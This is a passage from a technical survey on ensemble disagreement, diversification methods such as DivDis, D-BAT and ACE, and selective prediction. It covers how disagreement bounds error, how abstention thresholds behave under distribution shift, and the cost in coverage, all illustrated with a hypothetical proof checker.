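In the ProcessBench example, every genuine dispute concerns a solution with a right answer and a wrong step, so the two rules always disagree in the same direction. An ACE bound split evenly between the two directions would force some disputes that neither rule supports. Daniels and colleagues have a variant that takes the most disputed items regardless of direction, which worked better on their unbalanced datasets.

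The mix rate also affects which measure of diversity works, and this explains a disagreement between researchers. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure, using an example of points on a square. The labelled points lie in two opposite corners, so a horizontal or a vertical line can separate the classes. The unlabelled points lie only in the other two corners, where the two lines always give opposite answers. If the first model has learned the horizontal line, maximizing disagreement finds the vertical one, while minimizing mutual information finds a diagonal. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirm this result but show that it reverses when the two lines give the same answer on half of the unlabelled points. Minimizing mutual information then finds the vertical line, and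 maximizing disagreement does not.

### Tests at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, including celebrity portraits, sentence pairs and Waterbirds-CC. In each training set, two rules fitted the labels perfectly. They varied the target items so that the rules differed on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them, and measured how accurately the two heads matched the two rules, relative to ordinary training.

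With a bound of 0.1, ACE was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it was the best at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, and both got worse as the mix rate moved away from those values, as the proofs suggest. D-BAT's median result was low throughout. Daniels and colleagues attribute this to datasets where neither rule is much simpler than the other. On those datasets, they say, the first model learns a mixture of the two rules, and a second model trained to disagree with it doesn't learn either rule cleanly.

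The researchers used true test labels to match heads with rules, so the scores show whether the ensemble contained the rules, not whether a team could have identified them. The experiments also varied how often two features appeared together, but did not make the target items harder in the way research proofs are harder than school proofs.

Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern for DivDis and D-BAT in separate tests. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate moved away from the one that worked best for each method. They saw no meaningful gain from training more than two hypotheses, and DivDis got worse with 64. The choice of architecture or pretraining mattered more, and the best choice beat the second best by 10 to 20 points.

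Benoit and colleagues also prove that a diverse set of hypotheses need not contain a good one. For example, if two target solutions are both valid, three hypotheses could label them V and F, F and V, and F and F. Every pair of hypotheses differs on at least half of the solutions, yet none gets more than one right. Such sets exist for larger numbers of items too. Training therefore has to favour plausible hypotheses as well as different ones, and the preference for plausible ones comes from the network and its pretraining.

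A team with no hard labels can't measure the mix rate directly. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with a range of bounds and measuring its loss on held-out items, which should rise once the bound exceeds the true rate. The signal was very strong on artificial images and moderate on realistic ones. But they chose the cut-off knowing the true mix rates and test results, so they have not yet shown that the procedure works without that knowledge.

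### Disagreement without target items

Scalable Ensemble Diversification, the method of Rubinstein and colleagues, needs no separate target set. It applies D-BAT's penalty to the labelled training items and gives more weight to the ones the ensemble finds hard:

weight = ensemble's loss on the item / (average loss in the batch)²

Early in training, the average loss might be 2 and a hard item's loss 4, which gives a weight of 1. Later, the losses might be 0.5 and 1, which gives a weight of 4. The item's loss is twice the average both times, but the push to disagree is stronger once the ensemble has learned enough for its errors to be informative. To save computing time, each batch applies the penalty to one random pair of members instead of every pair.

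The members must fit the label of a hard item and also disagree about it. These requirements conflict, so the outcome depends on the strength of the penalty. In the version that was best at detecting images from unfamiliar categories, the five members gave an average of 1.36 distinct labels on ordinary ImageNet images and 4.68 on photographs from the nature site iNaturalist. Its accuracy on the ordinary images was 82.9%, compared with 85.5% for a plain deep ensemble. In the version that was best at detecting corrupted images, the members gave five different labels to practically every image, corrupted or not, and accuracy on ordinary images was 1.0%.

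Even that second version separated heavily corrupted images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.89. It used a finer score, which takes the highest probability that any member gives each label and adds these up over all labels. This score averaged 3.98 on ordinary images and 4.46 on heavily corrupted ones. An ensemble can therefore be good at detecting unusual inputs even if it is useless at answering ordinary ones. A further doubt for easy-to-hard problems is that the hardest school solutions may not raise the same questions as research proofs.

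### What this means for abstention

When the loss rewards disagreement, the training setup partly determines the disagreement rate. Suppose DivDis is trained once on moderately hard target solutions and once on extremely hard ones, and the heads accept half of the solutions each time. If training succeeds, the heads will differ on about half of the solutions either way, so the rate can't show which set is harder. The choice of method also affects coverage. If the true rules differ on 10% of items and the system abstains on every dispute, ACE with a bound of 0.1 could leave 90% coverage. DivDis would leave 50%, and D-BAT, if fully successful, would leave none.

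Disagreement between heads can still be informative, but more about competing rules than about difficulty. A sharp photograph of a duck standing on grass is easy for a person, yet heads trained on Waterbirds-CC ought to disagree about it, because the bird and the background point to different labels. A blurred duck on a lake is harder to recognize, but both rules give "waterbird". Abstaining when heads disagree is sensible for the first photograph if nobody knows which rule is right, but it doesn't help with the second, where the rules give the same label.

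The heads can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the task. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce diverse rules when telling the target items from the training items is easier than learning a new feature. For example, a second proof checker could recognize research solutions by their length and reverse the first checker's verdict on all of them. It would fit every school label and disagree on every target item without learning anything new about validity. DivDis and ACE don't reward total reversal, but a checker could satisfy them by reversing the first checker's verdict only on some solutions, such as those with many citations. Daniels and colleagues list disagreement based on unrelated features as a basic limitation of their method.

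With images, developers can sometimes catch this by looking at which regions each head uses. *Diversify and Disambiguate* does so for pictures that combine a digit with a car or truck, and finds that one head focuses on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A long proof has no such obvious regions to check. The problem may be worse when all the target items are harder, because the heads then have more ways to tell them from the training items. Daniels and colleagues raise a similar concern about their test on detecting tampered measurements, where the target items were harder throughout. They say the heads may have been more likely to disagree even where the intended rules agreed.

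## When disagreement reveals error, and when it cannot

Training can produce ensemble members that disagree, but a system that abstains when they do still answers every item they agree on. How often those answers are wrong depends on how often the members make the same errors. Simple arithmetic shows how much we can infer about this from the disagreement rate.

### A floor under error

Suppose two members answer questions that have two possible answers. If they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Adding the two error rates therefore counts each disputed item once and each joint error twice, and dividing by two gives

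average error = (disagreement rate / 2) + joint error rate

If two ensemble members are each wrong on 30% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of items and they disagree on 42%. Half the disagreement rate (21%) plus the rate at which both are wrong (9%) equals each member's error rate (30%). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree. The table adds two other cases and shows how a system would do if it answered only when the two members agreed.

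| Overlap of errors | Joint error | Disagreement | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Independent | 9% | 42% | 58% | 16% |
| Two-thirds shared | 20% | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| Identical | 30% | 0% | 100% | 30% |

A team without labels can measure only disagreement and coverage. If two members answer binary questions and disagree on 42% of them, their average error is at least 21%, but it could be as high as 79% if they are wrong on every item where they agree. For example, two independent members that are each wrong 70% of the time disagree on 42% of items, and 84% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

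The floor applies to the members' average error, not to the error of the system's final answers. In an ensemble of two, one member could be right in every dispute, and in a larger ensemble the majority could be.

For larger ensembles, the identity holds as an average over all pairs. The five invented checkers described earlier had an average error of 37% on their six solutions. Half the disagreement rate accounts for about 13 points of this, and joint error for about 23. Item 6, which all five wrongly accepted, contributes 17 of those 23 points. The votes on a single item can give a higher minimum error rate than pairwise disagreement does. If five checkers split three to two, at least two of them (40%) must be wrong, while half the pairwise disagreement rate is 30%.

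With more than two options, the identity needs a third term for items on which the members are wrong in different ways:

average error = (disagreement rate / 2) + rate of shared wrong answers + (rate of different wrong answers / 2)

If two independent members again have 30% error, but now choose among four options with wrong answers spread evenly, they give the same wrong answer on 3% of items and different wrong answers on 6%. Disagreement rises to 48%, and selective risk falls from 16% to 6%. The only errors that disagreement does not reveal are shared wrong answers, so any upper limit on selective risk requires an assumption about how common they are.

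### If the ensemble contains the correct rule

The strongest assumption is that one ensemble member is always right, even if nobody knows which. A unanimous answer must then be correct, because it matches that member's answer.

El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a method they call perfect learning. It starts with a class of candidate rules that includes the correct one, and keeps every rule that fits all the training labels. It answers an item only if all the remaining rules agree, so its selective risk, the error rate on the items it answers, is zero. They also prove that no other method that guarantees zero error can answer more items. If a method answered "valid" where one remaining rule said "flawed", it could be wrong, because that rule fits the labels equally well and might be the correct one.

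*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the same idea to translating questions into formal queries. The training pairs do not show which word produces which part of the query. But if a system knows the queries for "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", it can work out "area of Ohio" by subtracting the second from the first and adding the third. Every mapping that fits the three examples gives this result, even if different mappings match words to different parts of the query.

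Infinitely many mappings can fit the examples once fractional values are allowed. Khani and colleagues prove that if two suitably random ones agree on an item, then with probability 1 all of them do. The proof relies on outputs being linear in the mapping and on any blend of two fitting mappings also fitting the examples. The guarantee does not extend to two neural networks trained with different random seeds.

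On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, the system made no errors in the answers it gave and recovered the full query for 59% of questions. The data violated some of the proof's assumptions, so the proof did not guarantee this result. When the assumptions do hold, unanimous answers are correct wherever the items come from, even if an adversary picks them, which makes the guarantee attractive for hard items.

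The "knows what it knows" learning framework adds feedback. Items arrive one at a time in any order, and the learner either answers or says that it doesn't know and then receives the correct answer. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, one of them correct, and the learner abstains whenever the remaining rules disagree. Each correct answer it then receives eliminates at least one wrong rule, so it abstains at most 999 times and never makes a mistake. If it always followed the majority of the remaining rules, it would make at most nine mistakes, because each one would eliminate at least half of the rules. Avoiding those mistakes could therefore take hundreds of abstentions, each requiring a reliable label for an item that may be hard to judge.

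### The cost in coverage

El-Yaniv and Wiener also calculate how much a system can answer under this rule. With N candidate rules and m training labels, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

coverage ≥ 1 − (0.69 × N + ln(1/δ)) / m

If there are fewer than N possible items, that smaller number replaces N. The table gives the guaranteed coverage for δ = 5%.

| Candidate rules | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
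|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 93% |
| 10,000 | none | 31% |

Guaranteeing high coverage with certainty takes many more labels than guaranteeing a low error rate in ordinary learning. A learner that picks any one of 1,000 rules that fits 1,000 labels, and answers everything, has an error rate of at most about 1% with the same confidence. That bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Coverage under unanimity can be much higher than the guarantee, but El-Yaniv and Wiener construct cases where it is nearly as low.

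With infinitely many rules, there may be no coverage. In one of El-Yaniv and Wiener's examples, the rules are straight lines and the items lie on two curved arcs that bulge towards each other. For each arc, the lines that fit the labels are certain to agree only inside the polygon whose corners are the arc's labelled points. The polygon touches the arc only at those corners, so a new item almost never falls inside it, no matter how many labels there are. However, El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove a useful coverage guarantee for straight-line rules when the items come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

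A very flexible class has a similar problem. If a network is large enough to memorize any set of labels, then for almost any new item, some setting of its weights fits the training data and labels the item valid, while another fits equally well and labels it flawed. If all these networks had to agree, the ensemble would almost never answer. A practical ensemble therefore has to leave out most of the rules that fit, and the guarantee holds only if the rules it leaves out are wrong.

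The coverage formula also assumes that new items come from the same source as the training items, but the zero-risk guarantee does not. In the earlier ProcessBench example, the final-answer rule and the every-step rule differ on about 2% of solutions to grade-school problems and 26% of solutions to olympiad-level ones. If these were the only two candidates and one was correct, the safeguard would work as intended on the harder items. Unanimous verdicts would be right at both levels, and coverage would fall from about 98% to 74%.

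### If the correct rule is missing

As long as a set of rules contains the correct one, adding a wrong rule lowers coverage but cannot cause an error. If the correct rule is removed, that guarantee no longer holds. The remaining rules may then agree on a wrong answer, with no disagreement to show that anything is wrong, as happened when all five checkers made the same mistake on item 6.

An ensemble of five networks is a small sample of the rules that fit the labels. The five training runs may all have missed the correct rule, even if the network could represent it. As the previous section explained, rewarding disagreement doesn't solve this, because a diverse set need not include a good rule. A small sample also makes coverage look better than it should, because a sixth network that had learned the correct rule would disagree with the other five on some of the items they agree on.

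Errors in the training labels can also exclude the correct rule, since it no longer fits every label. Khani and colleagues handle this by allowing a rule to contradict up to a fixed number of labels. This restores the guarantee if no more labels than that are wrong, but it also lets more rules fit, so fewer items get a unanimous answer.

Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop the assumption that the class contains a perfect rule. Their system aims to match the best available rule on every item it answers, and the share of items it rejects shrinks as the number of labels grows. But the best available rule may make mistakes, which the system then repeats. The exact method is also hard to compute, so they tested an approximation. A team with labels only for easy items has a further problem, because the best rule for school solutions may not be the best one for research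 solutions.

### When disagreement equals error

A different approach estimates the error rate without assuming that any member is perfect. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. The two could have disagreed at any rate from zero to twice their average error rate, but their disagreement rate was close to their error rate. For example, networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, had an average error of 33.7% and a disagreement rate of 30.7% when only their starting weights differed. If the two rates were equal on questions with two possible answers, the rate at which both networks were wrong would be exactly half their average error rate.

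Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two runs disagree equals their error rate, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. In a calibrated ensemble, when a share q of the runs votes for a label, that label is correct on a share q of such items. For example, if 80% of the runs label each of 100 solutions valid, two random runs disagree on each solution with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 of the solutions are valid, and 20% of the runs are wrong about each of those. The other 20 are flawed, and 80% of the runs are wrong about each. The average error rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80%, also 32%.

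The equality between disagreement and error does not hold for individual items. Disagreement is 32% on all 100 solutions, but the ensemble members' average error is 20% on the valid ones and 80% on the flawed ones, so disagreement cannot separate the two groups. It can still help decide when to abstain, because in a calibrated ensemble the majority is wrong more often on items with closer votes. The majority here is wrong on 20% of the solutions, while a 95% majority would be wrong on 5%.

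That benefit comes from calibration, not from the equality, which can hold without calibration. Jiang and colleagues prove this with a numerical example, restated here in terms of proof checking. Each group contains half of the solutions.

| | Votes for "flawed" | Disagreement | Truly flawed | Average error of a run | Error of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10% | 18% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
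| Group 2 | 20% | 32% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| All solutions | 15% | 25% | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

Overall disagreement and overall error are both 25%. Yet a system that abstained on the more disputed group would drop the solutions that the majority always gets right, and its selective risk would double from 12.5% to 25%. Disagreement can therefore predict the overall error rate without being useful for deciding when to abstain.

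Disagreement and error can be equal on average without matching on each item. Jiang and colleagues report that, in measurements by Nakkiran and Bansal, many items have more disagreement than error, many others have more error than disagreement, and the differences happen to cancel out. They report that this refutes a simple explanation for the equality, in which every item is either so easy that all runs get it right or so hard that they all guess at random. If that were true, disagreement would match error on every item, with both at zero on the easy items and, with two options, 50% on the hard ones.

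With two options, if a share p of the runs gets an item right, disagreement is 2p(1 − p) and error is 1 − p. Disagreement exceeds error when p is between one half and one, and falls short of it when p is below one half. Average disagreement therefore equals average error only when the items that most runs get right balance those that most get wrong. Harder items can upset this balance if more of them mislead most of the runs. Disagreement will then underestimate error, and a system that relies on it may abstain too rarely.

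### Failures under shift

Jiang and colleagues also tested pretrained networks on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches that cover the same seven categories. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on all four.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Cartoons | 3% | 4% |
| Cartoons | Art | 26% | 25% |
| Art | Sketches | 39% | 36% |
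| Sketches | Photographs | 52% | 29% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67% | 21% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 72% | 25% |

The equality held approximately for most combinations, including some with a large rise in error, but it failed badly in the last three rows. Moving from photographs to cartoons produced slightly less disagreement than moving from cartoons to art, even though the error was more than twice as high.

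The identity for several options implies that two networks trained on photographs, with 67% error and 21% disagreement on the cartoons, give the same wrong answer on 46% to 57% of them. A system that abstained only when the networks disagreed would answer 79% of the cartoons and get 58% to 72% of those answers wrong.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error cannot exceed a measure of how badly calibrated the ensemble is. When the ensemble was trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, that measure was 1.07, which set the limit above 100 percentage points, larger than any possible gap. Computing the measure also requires labels for the new items. Kirsch and Gal (2022) call the approach circular in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* because anyone with those labels could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this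 limitation, but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new items resemble the training data.

Kirsch and Gal also give a shorter proof that makes the result less surprising. The disagreement rate is the error rate the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true label probabilities. The theorem therefore means that an ensemble with accurate probabilities accurately predicts its own error rate. It also applies to a single model that outputs probabilities.

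They then trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its own test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten categories. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. So the assumption was weakest where disagreement was highest. Even so, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement on both sets. Disagreement was still a good guide to which groups of images had more errors, although calibration doesn't explain why.

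### A ceiling from a hostile critic

Two networks trained in the same way may miss the same rule. A third approach looks for the rule that would make the deployed model look worst. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the *disagreement discrepancy* between two rules as their disagreement rate on the new items minus their disagreement rate on the training distribution. If one of the two is the correct rule, disagreement with it is simply error. It follows that

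error on new items = error on familiar items + discrepancy between the model and the correct rule

Since nobody has the correct rule for the new items, Rosenfeld and Garg train a *critic* to replace it. The critic learns to agree with the model on familiar items and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct rule, then with probability at least 1 − δ

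error on new items ≤ measured error on familiar items + critic's measured discrepancy + √[(n + 4t) ln(1/δ) / (2nt)]

where n is the number of familiar items and t the number of new ones. The last term allows for sampling error.

Suppose a proof checker is wrong on 2% of 5,000 held-out school solutions. A critic disagrees with it on 3% of those solutions and on 33% of 5,000 research solutions, a discrepancy of 30 points. With δ = 1%, the sampling term is 4.8 points. The checker's error on research solutions is at most the sum of its school error, the discrepancy and the sampling term, or about 37%. This calculation needs no labels for the research solutions. With only 68 research solutions, the sampling term would be 19 points and the upper bound about 51%.

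Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound depends on an assumption about the critic. They acknowledge that no bound on error under distribution shift is possible without some assumption, and that theirs is equivalent to the bound itself apart from sampling terms. They argue that nobody chose the correct rule to make this particular model fail, so a critic built for that purpose should usually make the model look worse than the correct rule does. They also restrict the critic to linear functions of the model's features or final scores. A more flexible critic makes the assumption more likely to hold but raises the upper bound on error, much as requiring a larger set of rules to agree makes unanimous answers more reliable but covers fewer items.

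The bound was tested on 11 sets of images with many kinds of shift. With critics that used the model's final scores, it held in 98.9% of cases and differed from the true accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. With critics that used the full features, it always held but was off by 28 points. A competing method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence was off by 7 points, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases. The looser bound is more useful to a team that needs to know how low accuracy could be.

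The bound held in only 75% of cases for models trained to represent new and familiar items similarly. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because such training removes the differences a critic needs to agree with the model on familiar items and disagree with it on new ones. A proof checker could have the same weakness for another reason. If its features carry no information about whether a step is justified, a critic that uses them can't flag missing steps, although the correct rule would.

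In a later paper, *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) point out that when new and familiar items overlap, the critic has to agree and disagree with the model on similar items. Their version of the bound gives less weight to disagreement in the overlap. This made the bound tighter, reducing the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of cases in which it held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in how the critics are trained. Because counts of disagreements change in jumps, training can't maximize disagreement directly and uses a smooth loss instead. They prove that with more than two labels, a critic can minimize the usual losses perfectly and still miss the largest discrepancy, which makes the upper bound too low. Their corrected loss lowers the probability of the model's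 answer without favouring any particular alternative, and it found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. But for small values of δ, the bound still failed more often than it should have with either loss. With two labels, such as "valid" and "flawed", the old and new losses are equivalent, so the flaw wouldn't affect the proof checker.

The ceiling applies to a whole population of items and does not show which answers are wrong. But a team could restrict the population to research solutions on which its ensemble agrees, then train a critic to dispute the ensemble's verdicts on them while still agreeing with it on school solutions. Success on many of these research solutions would show that a simple rule can fit the easy cases and still reject much of what the ensemble agreed on. Failure would be reassuring only to the extent that the critic could have represented the correct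 rule.

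## Setting the threshold and what it costs in coverage

A system that abstains needs a disagreement score for each item and a threshold on that score. Developers can test both on school solutions, where they have labels, but the threshold matters most on research solutions, where they have few or no labels.

### Scoring disagreement

Suppose five proof checkers give a solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 of being valid. Three would accept it and two reject it. The simplest score is the *vote share* of the most common answer, here 60%. *Pairwise disagreement*, the measure used so far, is also 60%, because six of the ten pairs disagree. The two scores rank items in the same order when there are two labels, but can differ when there are more. For example, votes of 3–2 and 3–1–1 have the same vote share, but pairwise disagreement is 60% for the first and 70% for the second.

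Both scores ignore how confident each checker is, but the *variance* takes this into account. The five probabilities average 0.6, and their variance, the average squared distance from 0.6, is 0.068. *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (Ding, Cao and Luo, 2023) uses a similar score for any number of labels, based on the distance between each member's full set of probabilities and the ensemble's average.

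*Entropy* measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. For two labels it is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is 0.5. The entropy of the ensemble's average splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The total doubt about this solution is 0.67, of which 0.52 is doubt within each checker and 0.15 comes from differences between checkers. The 0.15 is mutual information, which here measures how much the verdict on one item depends on the choice of checker. DivDis instead uses mutual information to compare two heads across many items.

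The table compares this solution with two others that have the same average probability.

| Probabilities of "valid" | Vote | Pairs that differ | Variance | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 3–2 | 6 of 10 | 0.068 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 from all five | 5–0 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 3–2 | 6 of 10 | 0.224 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

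Counting votes gives the first and third solutions the same score, although the checkers contradict each other far more confidently on the third. Mutual information separates them, but it ranks the second solution as the safest, even though every checker there gives its own verdict a 40% chance of being wrong. A team that wants to catch cases where individual checkers are unsure, as well as cases where they follow competing rules, can use the entropy of the average prediction or simply the highest average probability, the usual score for a deep ensemble.

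### Risk-coverage curves

Each threshold gives one coverage and one selective risk. The *risk-coverage curve* shows how the two change as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Suppose a model answers five items and gets one wrong. If the score ranks the wrong answer last, selective risk is zero until coverage reaches all five items, when it rises to 20%, so the average is 4%. If the score ranks the wrong answer first, the risks are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%, and the average is 46%.

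A more accurate model tends to have a smaller area even if its scores are no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore often subtract the area the model would have if its scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one. The difference, called the *excess area*, is zero for the first ranking above and 42 percentage points for the second.

The curve depends only on how the score orders the items, so a well-calibrated score can still be useless for abstaining. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one is badly calibrated but separates them perfectly.

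Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this difference on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. For a small network, temperature scaling cut the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but the excess area only from 0.086 to 0.085. An ensemble of five networks reduced the excess area to 0.065 because averaging changed the order of the answers.

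Calibration is still useful for choosing a threshold. If a confidence of 0.95 means a 5% chance of error, a team can set the threshold without labels. But this has to hold on the hard items, and the team can't check whether it does without labels for them.

### The same rule on easy and hard items

Suppose five checkers judge 1,000 easy items and 1,000 hard ones. They are unanimous on 900 of the easy items, and 18 of those verdicts are wrong. On the hard items, they are unanimous on 600, and 150 of those verdicts are wrong. If the system answers only when all five agree, its coverage is 90% on the easy items and 60% on the hard ones, and its selective risk is 2% on the easy items and 25% on the hard ones.

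The table adds invented figures for more permissive rules, where the system gives the majority verdict.

| Dissenters allowed | Coverage, easy | Selective risk, easy | Coverage, hard | Selective risk, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.0% | 60% | 25.0% |
| One | 96% | 3.1% | 82% | 29.3% |
| Two | 100% | 4.6% | 100% | 32.5% |

The share of disputed items rises from 10% on easy items to 40% on hard ones, and disputed verdicts are wrong more often than unanimous ones at both levels. Abstaining on every disputed hard item avoids 175 of the majority's 325 errors but also discards 225 right answers. The 2% error rate measured on easy items can't be used to estimate the remaining risk on hard ones, where the checkers may share a rule that no longer works. The team can't reduce that risk with a stricter threshold, because five votes allow nothing stricter than unanimity.

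Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use a classical result about hypothesis tests to show that the best score for ranking answers is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common an input is among the items the model gets right with how common it is among those it gets wrong. In the example, unanimity is 2.4 times as common among the majority's right verdicts as among its wrong ones on easy items, but only 1.4 times as common on hard items. The votes still rank answers in the correct order on hard items, but a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence. Heng and Soh estimate the ratio from training items that the model classified rightly and wrongly, which isn't possible for an ensemble that fits all its easy labels, because it has no training errors.

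An overall selective risk that looks acceptable can hide a high error rate on hard items. If one item in ten is hard and the rest are easy, the unanimous verdicts have an overall selective risk of 3.6%, but nearly half of the wrong answers come from the hard tenth.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar data

Rabanser and Papernot measured the distance between real and ideal accuracy at each level of coverage. In the example, this gap is two percentage points for unanimous verdicts on easy items and 25 points on hard ones. In their experiments, the gap grew as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and it was also larger on cancer slides from a hospital outside the training data. The research is also part of a doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025). They prove that the gap has an upper limit made up of several parts:

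gap ≤ label noise + model limits + ranking error + sampling error + training flaws and shift

Label noise comes from items whose correct answer the input doesn't determine. Model limits are errors made because the network can't represent the best rule. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong items. Sampling error comes from testing on a finite number of items. The last part covers imperfect training and distribution shift. Each part suggests a different remedy, such as cleaner labels, a larger network or an ensemble. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the parts interact, so a team can't always tell which one is causing the problem.

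A threshold can still work when the data change. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and asked it to state its confidence. Ortiz then reduced the number of frames from up to 18 to six. With a threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while selective risk barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%. This is the result a team would want, but each risk figure is based on fewer than 20 errors, and the study used a single model instead of an ensemble.

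Ortiz nevertheless concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect missing evidence, because its average stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 when it lost two-thirds of the frames. But its error rate without abstention rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a small drop in confidence was roughly appropriate. A second test, which took confidence from the model's output probabilities, supports Ortiz's conclusion better. When the model saw only the first half of each video, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.87 to 0.86.

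Larger changes in the data make thresholds less reliable. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small language models that choose from a list of options. They set thresholds for a 10% selective risk using familiar tasks and two unfamiliar ones, then applied them to nine other kinds of shifted data with three training seeds each. With the highest probability as the score, the smaller Qwen3 model exceeded the target risk in 15 of 27 tests. With a learned score that also used the number of options and the margin between the top two, it did so in five. The better score couldn't fix every case. On questions about bank customers' requests and financial tweets, 30% to 60% of even the model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong.

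Thresholds can also be too strict on new data. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), thresholds set on MMLU's academic questions made Qwen and Gemma models abstain on every school science question in ARC. By contrast, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found that thresholds chosen on one set of long factual answers kept risk roughly at its target on another. The direction and size of the error depend on the pair of datasets, so a threshold's success on one new dataset is weak evidence that it will work on another.

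### Testing whether a vote is stable

The majority answer from five networks depends partly on luck, because another five trained in the same way could produce a different one. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) use a statistical test to guard against this. They take the votes for the two most common answers and calculate the probability of a split at least that uneven if both answers were equally common among all possible training runs. The system answers only if that probability is at most α, which they usually set at 5%.

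An ensemble of five networks can never pass this test, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. The system therefore abstains on every item. Ten networks can pass with one dissenter (2.1%) but not with two (10.9%), and 20 can pass with five (4.1%).

For each item, the test guarantees with probability at least 1 − α that the system either abstains or gives the answer the training method most often produces. Black and colleagues tried it on seven datasets about finance, medicine and clothing. Ensembles of ten models never contradicted each other on a test item. They abstained on 3% to 6% of items in six of the datasets and on 29% in the seventh, which had only 800 training examples.

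The most common answer in an ensemble can still be wrong. On data about doses of the drug warfarin, abstention made the answers reproducible but hardly more accurate. Ensembles of ten models abstained on 5.0% of patients and were wrong about 30.5% of the rest, while an ordinary ensemble that always answered was wrong about 31.2% of all patients.

Adding networks makes the test easier to pass. With 20 networks, abstention on the warfarin data fell to 3.1%, and the error rate among the answers rose slightly to 30.9%. If all the networks must agree, adding more can only reduce coverage. A team should therefore decide whether it wants a reproducible answer or a chance to discover a rare but correct rule. For the second purpose, a single network that disagrees with the other 19 could be the most valuable, and this test would discard its answer.

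### Why ensembles help on disputed items

Averaging several networks can also make the accepted answers more accurate. To find the source of this benefit, Ding and colleagues sorted the test items in six image and text datasets by how much the members' probabilities differed. When they used the full ensemble only on the more disputed half and a single network on the other half, the risk-coverage curve almost matched that of the full ensemble. When they did the reverse, the curve almost matched that of the single network.

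Their proof simplifies this pattern by assuming two kinds of items. On *definite* items, all members give identical probabilities. On *ambiguous* items, the probabilities vary and may be correlated, but not perfectly. The proof also assumes that a single network sometimes gives near-certain answers on both kinds of items, and that these answers are wrong more often on ambiguous ones.

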